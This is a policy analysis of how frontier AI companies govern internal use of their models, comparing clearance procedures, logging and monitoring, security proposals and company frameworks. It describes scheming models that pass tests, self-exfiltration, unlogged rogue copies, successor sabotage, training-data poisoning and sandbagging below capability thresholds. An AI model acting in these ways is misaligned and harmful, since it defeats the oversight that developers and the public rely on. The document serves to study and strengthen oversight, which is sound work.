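Stix and colleagues looked specifically for cases where a regulator oversees a product before its sale. Their comparison therefore shows that such oversight is workable in some dangerous industries, but can't show that it is normal across them. Parts of it would carry over to AI quite easily. A regulator, or the company itself, could require clearance for handling a model rather than for selling it. The clearance could limit which teams use an agent, for how long and with which permissions. The company would supply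 the evidence and have to tell its staff about known risks.

Other parts would not carry over so easily:

- **Validated tests.** Toxicologists can give animals increasing doses of a pesticide and measure the effect. There is no equally established test for whether an agent will sabotage its developer, and a pesticide can't behave better because it is in a laboratory. A scheming model might.
- **A stable product.** A pesticide is the same substance after the trial as before. A company may fine-tune its model, replace one snapshot with another, or connect the agent to a new tool a week after the test. Someone has to decide which of these changes require a new clearance.
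- **An existing regulator.** The EPA has procedures and staff for judging applications. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), there is no standard procedure even for reporting on models in internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps* adds that regulators under the federal framework could request code and weights, but would already have to know which company to investigate, because purely internal systems give them no signal.

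The limits on quantity don't suit AI agents well either. Exposing fewer people to a chemical reduces the possible harm roughly in proportion, but a single agent with access to the training code could do more damage than a thousand that only summarise documents. A limit on permissions would therefore matter more than a limit on users.

A chemical company earns little from a new substance until it can sell it, whereas an AI company benefits from a new agent as soon as the agent starts work. Delaying internal use therefore deprives the AI company of those benefits from the first day of the delay.

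### When a wait is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows what the case for waiting depends on. All the numbers here are made up for illustration.

Let *p* be the chance that a new agent has a serious fault, and *L* the loss if the company puts the faulty agent to work. The company can wait *d* days and use the time for testing, which catches a share *c* of such faults before they do harm. Each day of waiting costs *V*, the value of the work the agent would have done. The wait is worth it when

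*p* × *c* × *L* > *d* × *V*

The left side is the loss that the company can expect to avoid, and the right side is the work it gives up.

Setting *V* to 1 measures everything in days of the agent's work. With a wait of 10 days that catches a fifth of serious faults (*c* = 0.2), *p* × *L* must exceed 10 ÷ 0.2, or 50. If the chance of a fault is 1%, the loss must exceed 5,000 days of the agent's work, or nearly 14 years. The loss from an accidentally deleted file would be far smaller, but the loss from a stolen frontier model might be large enough, especially if the calculation includes harm to people outside the company.

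The result is very sensitive to *c*:

| Share of serious faults that a 10-day wait catches (*c*) | *p* × *L* must exceed | Loss needed if *p* is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 days of work |
| 50% | 20 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 50 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 200 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100,000 |

People who argue about whether to delay internal use mostly argue about *p* and *L*, but the case for waiting also depends on *c*, the share of faults the wait would catch. A wait that catches 1% of faults needs a danger fifty times as great to justify it as one that catches half. A company can learn something about *c* by building test models with deliberate faults and counting how many its evaluators find, though planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

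Unfortunately, *c* is likely to be lowest for the faults with the largest *L*. A clumsy agent that deletes files will probably do so during the tests, while a scheming model would wait until they are over. Ten more days of the same tests might reveal almost nothing about such a model, so the company would do better to develop different tests or permanently withhold the most dangerous permissions.

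The length of the wait needs its own calculation, because the first day of testing usually finds more than the tenth. Suppose testing catches 10% of serious faults on the first day and another 10% over the next nine. If *p* × *L* is 60, the full wait saves 12 and loses 10 through delay, so it passes the test with a net gain of 2. But stopping after the first day saves 6 and loses only 1, for a net gain of 5.

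The result also depends on whose losses are counted. If the company would bear only a tenth of *L*, a ten-day wait is worthwhile for the company only when *p* × *L* exceeds 500, rather than 50. Between those two figures, the wait is worthwhile for society, but the company has a financial reason to skip it. This is a more exact version of the 2025 claim that companies left to themselves will take too little care.

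The formula leaves out false alarms, which add to the cost of testing, and assumes that the company repairs or withdraws an agent once it finds a fault. It also treats the ten days as risk-free, although a thief could steal the weights in that time.

### When nobody knows the odds

The calculation needs a value for *p*, and for a new kind of agent there may be no good way to get one. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* discusses decisions where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, and names AI as a potential example. One appealing response is to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

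Taken literally, maximin implies that the company should not wait. The worst outcome without a wait is that a faulty agent causes the loss *L*. With a wait, the tests could still miss the fault, and the company would then suffer the same loss ten days later and lose ten days of work as well. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose proposal Steel discusses, would use maximin only under narrow conditions, including that the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe and sacrifices very little. An imperfect test doesn't meet these conditions. Never giving an agent access to its own weights comes closer to meeting them, if the agent doesn't need that access for its work.

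A different rule, minimax regret, handles the problem better. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, apply it to a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively, without knowing how likely the patient is to be ill. If the doctor knows only that the probability lies in some range, the rule is to treat if the midpoint of that range is above the break-even probability.

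The same reasoning applies to the ten-day wait. With *c* at 0.2 and *L* at 10,000, the break-even value of *p* is 0.5%. Suppose experts agree only that *p* is between 0.1% and 2%. The midpoint, 1.05%, is above the break-even value, so the company should wait. If *p* is really 2%, skipping the wait leaves the company 30 worse off than waiting. If *p* is really 0.1%, waiting leaves it 8 worse off than skipping the wait.

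So precaution is useful when *p* is unknown, because it lets the company decide without settling on a single number. But the answer depends on the ends of the range. If someone insists that *p* could be anything from 0 to 100%, the midpoint is 50%, which makes almost any wait look justified. Dominitz and Manski propose giving less weight to possibilities that seem less realistic. In the example, if the 2% figure gets a fifth of the weight of the 0.1% figure, the regret from skipping the wait falls from 30 to 6, which is less than 8, so the recommendation changes to skipping the wait.

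There may also be dangers that nobody has thought of. Dominitz and Manski quote the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, who think the case for precaution is strongest when one option has well-understood consequences and the other depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks alone will make the less understood option look too good. The consequences of a short wait before giving a new agent broad permissions are fairly well understood, but this isn't true of a wait of several years, because the world might change in the meantime in ways that are just as hard to foresee.

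People often pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster. Sunstein gives the example of choosing between a certain loss of $20 and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs $19.80 on average, yet most people prefer to lose the $20. For the same reason, a government might reasonably want a company to wait even if the expected harm avoided is slightly smaller than the expected loss from waiting.

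### Learning from use, and the cost to safety research

One objection to any check before internal use is that people learn things from using an agent that no test would have revealed. This is clearly true of rare faults. If an agent does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, a 300-task test has about a 3% chance of revealing it, compared with about 95% over 30,000 tasks of ordinary work.

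If a company grants permissions without taking precautions first, it discovers faults through the damage they cause. That may be acceptable if the damage is a broken experiment that someone can repeat, but not if model weights end up on a stranger's computer. It therefore makes sense to begin with work where mistakes are reversible. Pesticide regulation works in roughly this way. The EPA allows field trials before registration and limits each trial through its permit.

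Restricted use also loses less work than a complete wait. If an agent working under tight limits still provides 70% of its usual value, a ten-day restriction loses 3 days of work instead of 10. With *c* at 0.2, *p* × *L* then only has to exceed 15. If experience with the agent raises *c* to 0.3, the threshold falls to 10. Restricted use can't show how an agent behaves once it has permissions worth abusing, so the company still needs to monitor it after lifting the limits.

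The other objection is that requiring clearance would slow down safety research. A rule that barred everyone from using a new model would also bar the researchers who have to test it. One solution could follow the research exemption for small quantities of a new chemical. A small team that had assessed the risks and informed everyone involved could study the model before it was cleared for other uses.

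The exemption should cover research *on* the agent, but not all research *by* the agent. A company might want its new model to design safety experiments or write the monitoring software for later models. This counts as safety research, but it is also among the jobs where a scheming model could do the most damage. Stix and colleagues mention the danger of using such a model in place of safety researchers.

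If agents do much of a company's safety research, delaying their use postpones work that could make later models safer, and *V* should include the value of that work. If this doubled *V*, the original threshold for *p* × *L* would rise from 50 to 100. But a gate on all internal use would also delay the company's work on more capable models, so its safety research would not necessarily fall further behind that work, though it would fall behind relative to companies without such a gate.

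## April to July 2025: the first proposals for governing internal use

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed a procedure for clearing a model before internal use. They were concerned that a scheming model could corrupt its successors and that a company could gather power unnoticed. Under the procedure, the company's internal deployment team tests the model and reports to an internal board, which decides whether internal use may begin. If the board approves, it writes a usage policy stating who may use the model and for what.

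The researchers who want a new model are usually in a hurry. Under this procedure, they neither test nor approve it.

### One model goes through the procedure

Suppose a company has just trained a model called Heron, and its researchers want Heron to work as an agent that reads experimental results, edits training code and starts new experiments. The example is invented, but the steps are the ones Stix and colleagues proposed.

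The company has already set two tripwires for research agents. A tripwire is a test result or capability level that triggers a precaution agreed in advance. If a model can finish a week-long research project without help, a person must review every change it makes to training code. If a model shows signs of scheming, it gets no access to training code. The company set these rules before anyone knew how useful Heron would be, because it is harder to agree on a burdensome precaution once a valuable model is ready to use.

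The internal deployment team now tests Heron. The team measures its research ability by giving it projects and counting how many it completes. Scheming is harder to test for, because a scheming model tries to look trustworthy. Evaluators generally create situations in which a model could gain by misbehaving and seems unobserved. They then examine what it does and, as far as they can, how it reasons.

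Heron finishes the research projects but shows no sign of scheming, so it has crossed one tripwire. The team reports this to the board, which allows Heron to start work provided a person reviews its changes.

The board's usage policy lets sixty researchers use Heron for experiments on small models. The security team may not use it, because it writes the code meant to contain agents like Heron. The policy also specifies which other AI systems may use Heron, as Stix and colleagues wanted. The company's older coding agent may prompt Heron to explain a failed experiment, but not to change code. Without this rule, anyone with access to the coding agent could use it to give Heron instructions, even if they weren't among the sixty researchers.

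Before Heron starts work, the company also writes a system card. Companies normally publish these at release. Stix and colleagues wanted a version before internal use, which the company would share selectively, for example with a government body that evaluates AI. The card might describe what Heron can do, how it did in the tests and which permissions it will have. Publishing everything would help rivals and thieves, but if the company told nobody outside, Heron could put it far ahead without any government noticing.

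The company also makes emergency plans with the government. For Heron, a plan might cover whom the company calls if the model copies its weights to an outside computer, who can order a shutdown, and which records staff must preserve. The board can't settle these matters alone, because once the weights are outside the company, it no longer controls every computer involved.

### What the procedure depends on

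If Heron is a schemer and passes the tests, the board will approve it on false evidence. The usage policy still offers some protection, because its limits apply whether or not anyone has detected a problem. For example, if the policy denies Heron access to the company's monitoring software, Heron can't easily tamper with it.

The tripwires also have to be set at the right level. If danger began at a certain task length, a tripwire at half that length would give about seven months' warning, provided progress was smooth and followed the doubling rate METR estimated in 2025. But a company's abilities advance in jumps, one model at a time. If Heron's predecessor was well below the tripwire, Heron could already be past the dangerous level, and the company would discover in the same week of testing that Heron had passed both.

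The board's decisions would also depend on who sits on it. A board of company executives would probably count only the company's own losses, and so skip some waits that are worthwhile for society. Outside members might give more weight to harm to the public, but they would depend on the internal team for information.

### Logging what agents do

Steven Adler's post *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* appeared on 4 April 2025, twelve days before Apollo's study. At a minimum, Adler wanted AI companies to log all internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs for signs of scheming and other problems, and follow up on anything worrying. These steps don't require a company to delay a model.

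He thought companies should do this even if they fully trust their employees, since an agent can misbehave while working for an honest engineer. If an engineer asks Heron to fix a bug and Heron also opens a file about how the company monitors its agents, the engineer may see only the repaired code, but a log would show that Heron opened the file. Logs also help against misuse by staff, because they show who asked for what.

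A large company's agents produce far more text than people can read. In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the research organisation GovAI says companies now use separate AI models to review the transcripts and flag suspicious activity for human reviewers to judge.

Even then, most of the alarms may be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents complete 100,000 sessions a day and do something dangerous in 10 of them. A monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the harmless sessions, or about 1,000. Reviewers receive 1,009 transcripts, and fewer than one in a hundred shows a real problem. At ten minutes each, reading them takes 168 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. If the monitor flagged only 0.1% of harmless sessions, there would be 109 transcripts, and two or three people could read them in a day. A company's ability to follow up on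 its logs therefore depends heavily on the monitor's false alarm rate.

A review after the fact comes too late for harms the company can't reverse. If Heron sends model weights to an outside computer on Monday and a reviewer notices on Wednesday, the company can learn from the log what it lost, but it can't undo the loss.

Logs are more useful against slow sabotage, because a company that still has them can work out when the tampering began and which snapshot is safe to restore. The 30-day minimum for keeping logs in Anthropic's 2023 policy also appears in a questionnaire sent to AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from advanced technology. Thirty days is plenty of time to catch an agent that misbehaves openly, but it may be too short if the fault shows up only when the next model behaves strangely three months later.

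The questionnaire in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) also lists several monitoring options. A company can plan to start logging once its models reach a certain capability, log everything now, or log everything and analyse every interaction for harmful use and unexpected actions by the AI. The most demanding option is live monitoring that automatically edits suspicious outputs or has the model produce new ones.

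Adler expected companies to need something like this last option in the near future, and he proposed running all internal use inside real-time control systems that could intervene in the most urgent cases. Such a system could stop Heron before the weights left the company. It would also make false alarms more disruptive. In the example above, a harmless session that the monitor flags takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time. If the system stopped every flagged session until a person had looked at it, about 1,000 ordinary tasks would halt each day. Limiting intervention to the most urgent cases, as Adler suggested, avoids much of this disruption.

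Both kinds of monitoring cover only the sessions that pass through the company's logging system. An agent could start a copy of itself elsewhere on the company's computers, where nothing records what it does. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), another proposal from April, describes this danger and gives the example of agents that plant malware in the systems a company uses for development. To detect unlogged copies, a company has to monitor its computers as well as its transcripts, for instance by accounting for all the computing power in use.

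### Protecting internal models from thieves and saboteurs

In a July 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Acharya and Delaney treated internal use as a security problem. They argued that internal models may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology, which makes them a target for theft, misuse and sabotage by sophisticated attackers, including states.

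In AI Frontiers that August, the two explained in more detail why internal models could be targets for theft. The cost of training a frontier model was approaching $1 billion, and training required chips that the United States tries to keep from its adversaries, so stealing a finished model could be more attractive than building one. A thief who waited for the public release would always be months behind, so catching up with the leading company would require stealing the internal model.

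Delaney and colleagues later gave outside thieves less attention in their 2026 guide to reporting on internal use, reasoning that an internal model's weights are probably no easier to steal than a public model's, and possibly harder. They concentrated instead on employees and on the models themselves. This is compatible with the 2025 argument, since an internal model's weights can be more valuable without being easier to steal.

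Outsiders might also want to tamper with a model rather than steal it. AI Frontiers notes that companies change their models often during development and testing, which gives saboteurs an opportunity. It cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 "poisoned" examples to its training data. Such an attack would happen before Apollo's internal deployment team saw the model, and the team might not find it, as the sleeper agents of 2024 showed.

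The danger can also come from the model. Acharya and Delaney expected that advanced internal models could learn harmful behaviour, and described three things such a model might do:

- **Internal rogue deployment.** The model makes unauthorised copies of itself on the company's own servers. Nothing leaves the company, so security that looks only for outgoing data would miss it.
- **Self-exfiltration.** The model leaks itself to computers outside the company, which then has no way to switch it off.
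- **Successor sabotage.** The model corrupts the development of later models.

Each of these needs a different defence. A company can look for rogue copies by checking what its servers are running, and can make self-exfiltration harder by limiting how much data can leave its network. To prevent successor sabotage, it has to control who and what can change its training code and data.

Acharya and Delaney wanted the industry to learn from the strict security of nuclear and biological research as the risks grow. They also wanted government, universities and companies to jointly develop security and safety measures specific to AI. Some older measures transfer directly, such as keeping a company's most sensitive computers off the internet, as other high-security organisations do. But AI Frontiers warns that isolated networks could slow development and put off talented staff used to Silicon Valley's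 open culture.

They recommended that the US government expand its evaluations to learn more about internal systems, and share intelligence to help companies defend themselves. The August article says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could do the evaluations. CAISI was already testing models for national security risks before release, under voluntary arrangements with companies, and could start earlier in a model's development. The article goes further on disclosure, saying the government must require companies to reveal more about their most capable internal systems and how they use and secure them. At least one leading company had itself called for mandatory disclosure.

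The article cites CRISP, a Department of Energy programme that already gives operators of critical infrastructure information about threats, as a model for sharing intelligence. The government could also stage mock attacks on AI companies, using what it knows about foreign states' methods. Key staff might need security clearances.

The article also describes a benefit of the gap between internal use and public release, which society could use as an "adaptation buffer". Cybersecurity firms, for example, could use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get access to a similar one. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic did something like this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners but did not put it on general sale. However, the buffer helps only those the company gives access to.

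AI Frontiers compares AI with nuclear power to persuade companies to accept standards early. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, public opposition led to such strict rules that construction of new US plants stalled until 2013. An AI disaster might provoke a similar reaction. The comparison is slightly oversimplified, because rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand also held back nuclear construction. But it does give companies a self-interested reason to prevent accidents in their internal use of AI.

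### How precautionary the proposals are

The three proposals would intervene at different moments and give different people a say.

| Proposal | What triggers action | Who decides | What they can block | Who learns of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stix and colleagues | A plan to use a new model internally; a crossed tripwire adds further precautions | The company's board, on the basis of its internal deployment team's report | The start of internal use, and particular users or tasks | The team and the board, and outsiders the company selects |
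| Adler | A worrying pattern in the logs; in the stronger version, a dangerous action in progress | The company's reviewers, or a real-time control system | Further misbehaviour after discovery; in the stronger version, the action itself | Mainly the company |
| Acharya and Delaney | Growing capabilities and growing threats | Companies, with help and evaluations from the government | Mainly access by thieves and saboteurs | The US government |

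Only Apollo's procedure is a gate. Adler's minimum is logging, which by itself prevents nothing, but it is more precautionary in one respect because it requires no evidence of danger. A company would log every internal use of a frontier model from the first day, whether or not the model had ever done anything suspicious, while tripwires require nothing until a model crosses one. Adler's proposal can cover every use because storing text is a very small burden compared with losing ten days of an agent's work.

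Apollo's procedure calls for a decision about every model but reserves its strongest measures for models that have shown a dangerous ability. If Heron had narrowly failed to finish the week-long project, the board could have let it change training code without human review. The burden is on the evaluators to find the danger rather than on the company to prove that there is none, which makes the tripwires one of the milder versions of the precautionary principle.

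The company could make its tripwires much stricter with a small change, by treating each one as crossed whenever its evaluators can't rule out the ability in question. An inconclusive test would then lead to more caution instead of less, and the company would have a reason to pay for better tests. But some harmless models would work under unnecessary limits, possibly for a long time, since no existing test can rule out scheming.

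Acharya and Delaney's plan is precautionary mainly in its timing, because they want companies to build up their security before a serious breach. In their August article, they call for standards that become stricter as models become more capable, with light oversight for basic systems. They argue that internal models should not be exempt, just as laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens are not. But neither logging nor better security would require Heron to get permission before starting work.

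By April 2026, Delaney had moved closer to putting the burden of proof on the company. Delaney and colleagues recommend that a company write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing why this is safe. They organise the argument around means, motive and opportunity, all of which an agent needs to cause serious harm. An agent's means are its abilities, its motive is any sign of harmful aims, and its opportunity comes from its permissions and from gaps in the company's monitoring.

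In a report on Heron, the company would have to admit that the model has the means, since it can do research without help. Evidence about motive would come from tests that tempt Heron to misbehave and from records of its past conduct. That evidence would probably be weak for a model that might be scheming, but the company could still argue that Heron has little opportunity, because a person reviews its changes and it can't reach the monitoring software. A tripwire based on ability covers only means. Under the newer approach, a company can use a very capable model if it controls the model's permissions well enough, so it has a reason to control them.

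Delaney and colleagues also define internal use more widely, to include public models that staff run with extra abilities, broader access or fewer safety filters. Six months after Heron's release, its developer might still be running a version that has access to the company's code and never refuses a request. A procedure that applied only to unreleased models would not cover that version.

However, a risk report can't stop a model unless someone who reads it has the power to do so. In Apollo's plan the board has that power, but the plan is voluntary. The company chooses the tripwires, appoints the board and selects the outsiders who see the system card. If a rival pulled ahead, the company could raise a tripwire or overrule the board. A government that had received the earlier system card might notice the change, but it would need legal authority to act.

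## April 2025 to February 2026: what companies' own policies required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out on 15 April 2025, the day before Stix and colleagues published their procedure. It applies to "any agentic system (including significant agents deployed only internally)" if the system substantially advances the frontier of what models can do. So at least one company already had some form of check before internal use, though how much the clause requires is a separate question. The policies of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which also changed several times over the following year, put the check at different points.

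### OpenAI tests some agents before internal use

Before deploying an agent covered by the framework, OpenAI must run automated tests and send the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel judges whether the agent has reached the High or Critical threshold in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. If it has, OpenAI writes a report on its safeguards, and the panel recommends whether to deploy the agent. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

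OpenAI requires this clearance before internal use, but many internal agents don't need it. The requirement applies only to agents with a plausible chance of reaching a tripwire whose risks OpenAI has not covered in an earlier safeguards report, and the panel decides doubtful cases.

The rule is also ambiguous about the most common situation, in which staff use a new model for some weeks before its release. OpenAI lists agents separately from models it plans to release, and requires tests "prior to deployment" but doesn't specify whether internal use of such a model counts as deployment. On a strict reading, OpenAI has to test the model before staff start working with it, while on a lenient one it can wait until release.

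The requirements after a positive test depend on the area. An agent rated High in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, because it might get around the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. For biological and chemical weapons, the guidelines call for safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. For self-improvement, the only requirement listed at High is tighter security.

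Suppose OpenAI had built Heron, the invented research agent from the previous section, and Heron was as useful as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI would rate it High for self-improvement and secure it against theft, but the guidelines for that rating don't call for safeguards against Heron sabotaging the research. OpenAI also has a general rule that systems rated High need adequate safeguards before deployment, and it might ask for a report on misalignment if Heron could also work for long periods without direction. OpenAI would have to halt further development only if Heron reached Critical, roughly the full automation of AI research, and the halt would last until it had worked out sufficient safeguards.

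*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, points out the same gap, that cybersecurity is the only area that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Its author still thought the new version handled misalignment during internal use much better than the old one. He or she mainly objected that the framework wasn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

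OpenAI accepts restricting an agent's permissions as a safeguard if this prevents the agent from carrying out the harm. Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether OpenAI had done this for an internal agent, because the company promises to publish its test results only for "major deployments". OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must acknowledge this publicly.

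OpenAI has since written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It covers models the company has released and, "in some cases", models in internal use that might get around oversight.

### Google DeepMind reviews models that speed up its research

In 2024, Google DeepMind mentioned monitoring internal use only as an example. Under version 3.0 of its framework, published on 22 September 2025, once a model reaches one of two tripwires for AI research, the company may not use it internally on a large scale until a governance body has approved a safety case. A safety case is a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the risks to an appropriate level. Google DeepMind (2025) explained in its announcement that it already reviewed safety cases before external launches and was extending the practice to internal use.

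The lower of the two tripwires is a strange basis for a check before use, because a model reaches it only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress has sped up substantially as a result. Taken literally, this means the company needs approval for extensive internal use only after such use is already under way. Google DeepMind can avoid this by setting an earlier alarm, based on tests or on its own rate of progress. The higher tripwire is easier to test for in advance. It is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

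The requirement doesn't extend to models that are dangerous in other ways. If a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, Google DeepMind has to review the safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. The company considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its own staff.

Google DeepMind revised the framework on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 applies the review to "high-risk" internal use instead of large-scale use, which is probably an improvement, since an agent's permissions matter more than the scale of its use. It also adds a lower threshold, for models that might be able to understand their circumstances and evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. If a model reaches that threshold, a governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before any high-risk internal use, and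 the company repeats the assessment periodically.

The weak point is when the company tests whether a model has reached a tripwire. Google DeepMind commits to a full assessment before a new model's first *external* deployment. It also evaluates snapshots during development "as appropriate", but has no deadline tied to internal use. The company could therefore give a new model high-risk work before the assessment that would have triggered a review. An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds that the process still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

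### Anthropic moved from advance safeguards to regular reports

Anthropic's 2023 policy came close to requiring clearance before internal use of ASL-3 models. The company relaxed this in October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Models on general release still had to withstand intensive attempts by testers to misuse them, but for internal use the company now required access controls and monitoring.

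In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. This went further than requiring clearance for internal use, because it could prevent a model from being trained at all. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next safety level.

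Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this on 24 February 2026. Anthropic reasoned that if it paused alone while less careful developers carried on, the world might end up less safe. It still promised to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can already make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

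Outside these two situations, the policy relies heavily on disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its public models. A report must also cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". If Anthropic identifies such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changes its risk analysis.

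Those 30 days start when Anthropic decides that the model qualifies. If staff began using a model on 1 March and Anthropic decided on 20 March that it qualified, the company would have until 19 April to publish, seven weeks after the first use. In its next risk report, Anthropic would then have to explain how it decided to use the model and whether that decision still looked reasonable.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, but the policy doesn't require a particular test or approval before internal use begins. Nor does it require the 24-hour check that Anthropic introduced in early 2026. Critics soon disputed whether the first risk report, from February 2026, covered everything it should have.

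Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic compares an internal model with the models in earlier risk reports instead of with its public models, and counts only risks from misalignment and automated research. Once a report has covered one powerful internal model, the company can use other, similarly risky models without having to include them in a report, unless they do large-scale, fully autonomous research.

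The reports do reveal models that the public can't use. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) describes an August report that discusses "Model 2", an unreleased successor to Claude Mythos 5. By the time outsiders learned about Model 2, Anthropic's researchers were already using it heavily to write software and automate engineering.

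The three policies stood as follows in December 2026, assuming that OpenAI had not replaced the version METR listed as current a year earlier.

| Company | Required before internal use | Which models | Version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Tests and a decision by the leadership | Agents that substantially advance the frontier and might reach a new tripwire | 2 (April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Approval of high-risk uses | Models that have reached a tripwire for AI research or for evading oversight | 3.1 (April 2026) |
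| Anthropic | No specific check; reports at set intervals or within 30 days of a decision that a model qualifies | Internal models much riskier than those already reported on, and any doing large-scale autonomous research | 3.4 (July 2026) |

Other developers' policies often gave them less reason to check a research agent. Only six of the twelve policies METR compared in December 2025 listed automated AI research as a danger. Meta's policy, for example, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. An agent that was good at AI research but no help with either could start work at Meta without reaching any threshold in the policy.

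### What companies said in a questionnaire

A company's actual practice may be stricter or looser than its published policy. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the answers that OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Z.ai gave to its questionnaire. Three questions were about "broad internal deployment", and not every company answered all of them.

The institute asked companies that had used outside evaluators whether the evaluators finished before or after broad internal use began. One company said before, and another said after. A third company had completed all its external tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyberattack ability before broad internal use began.

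It also asked what level of safety testing a company requires before broad internal use. One company said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal use, while another said it required the same effort as for external use. OpenAI repeated its policy that models at or near the Critical level need extra safeguards during development, and added that it had no Critical models. It didn't mention its clause on internal-only agents, the most relevant part of its framework, so it left unclear what it required of less dangerous models.

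The last of the three questions was about safeguards during internal use. Two companies allowed only staff with a legitimate research need to use helpful-only models, and only for a limited time. One of these also logged all inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and the other had protections against misuse while a model was running. Another company wrote that its safeguards varied with the product, the type of harm and the use. OpenAI referred to its previous answer. No company selected live monitoring or analysis of every internal interaction for abnormal activity, although Adler had called for both that April.

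These answers are weak evidence of what companies do, because the companies were describing their own practices and each could decide for itself when internal use became "broad". A company whose outside evaluators finished late may have run thorough tests of its own earlier. Equal effort for internal and external use could mean a lot of effort or very little. The most believable answer is probably the one that admitted to having no formal requirements, because a company has little to gain from making that up.

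### Anthropic's sabotage reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to commit sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe, whether in internal or public use. Anthropic let METR examine the argument and publish its disagreements.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the nine routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered. Most involve the company that builds the model. A model could do deliberately poor safety research, hide weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models, poison future models' training data, or keep an unauthorised copy of itself running on the company's computers. Two others involve sabotage inside rival AI developers and major governments.

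Anthropic's case depended on three general claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks, even when someone told it to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

In terms Delaney and colleagues later used, the first two claims are about the model's means and the third is about its motive. Anthropic also considered safeguards that would limit the model's opportunity.

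METR read the unredacted report and a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and interviewed key employees. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only "mostly" agreed with the second and third claims. METR raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier draft of its review. These fell to 9 and 3 in the final version, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response.

METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Opus 4 writes out its reasoning, and Anthropic treated the lack of suspicious reasoning as evidence that the model wasn't scheming. METR thought a model might pursue a misaligned goal "instinctually", without ever writing it down, particularly if training had put pressure on what it wrote. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, based on the model's limited abilities and experience with earlier models.

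Anthropic and METR also disagreed about whether a misaligned model would gain from sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests. Anthropic argued that it usually wouldn't, because staff would use a weak model less and give it fewer permissions. METR replied that a model might accept this in order to mislead researchers about how fast AI was improving, while it waited for a more capable successor or a better opportunity. If METR is right, sandbagging is also a problem for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clearance rules, which depend on tests of ability. A model that hid its abilities could stay below the threshold and start work without further review. If OpenAI finds a model sandbagging, it plans to use a better testing method or assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

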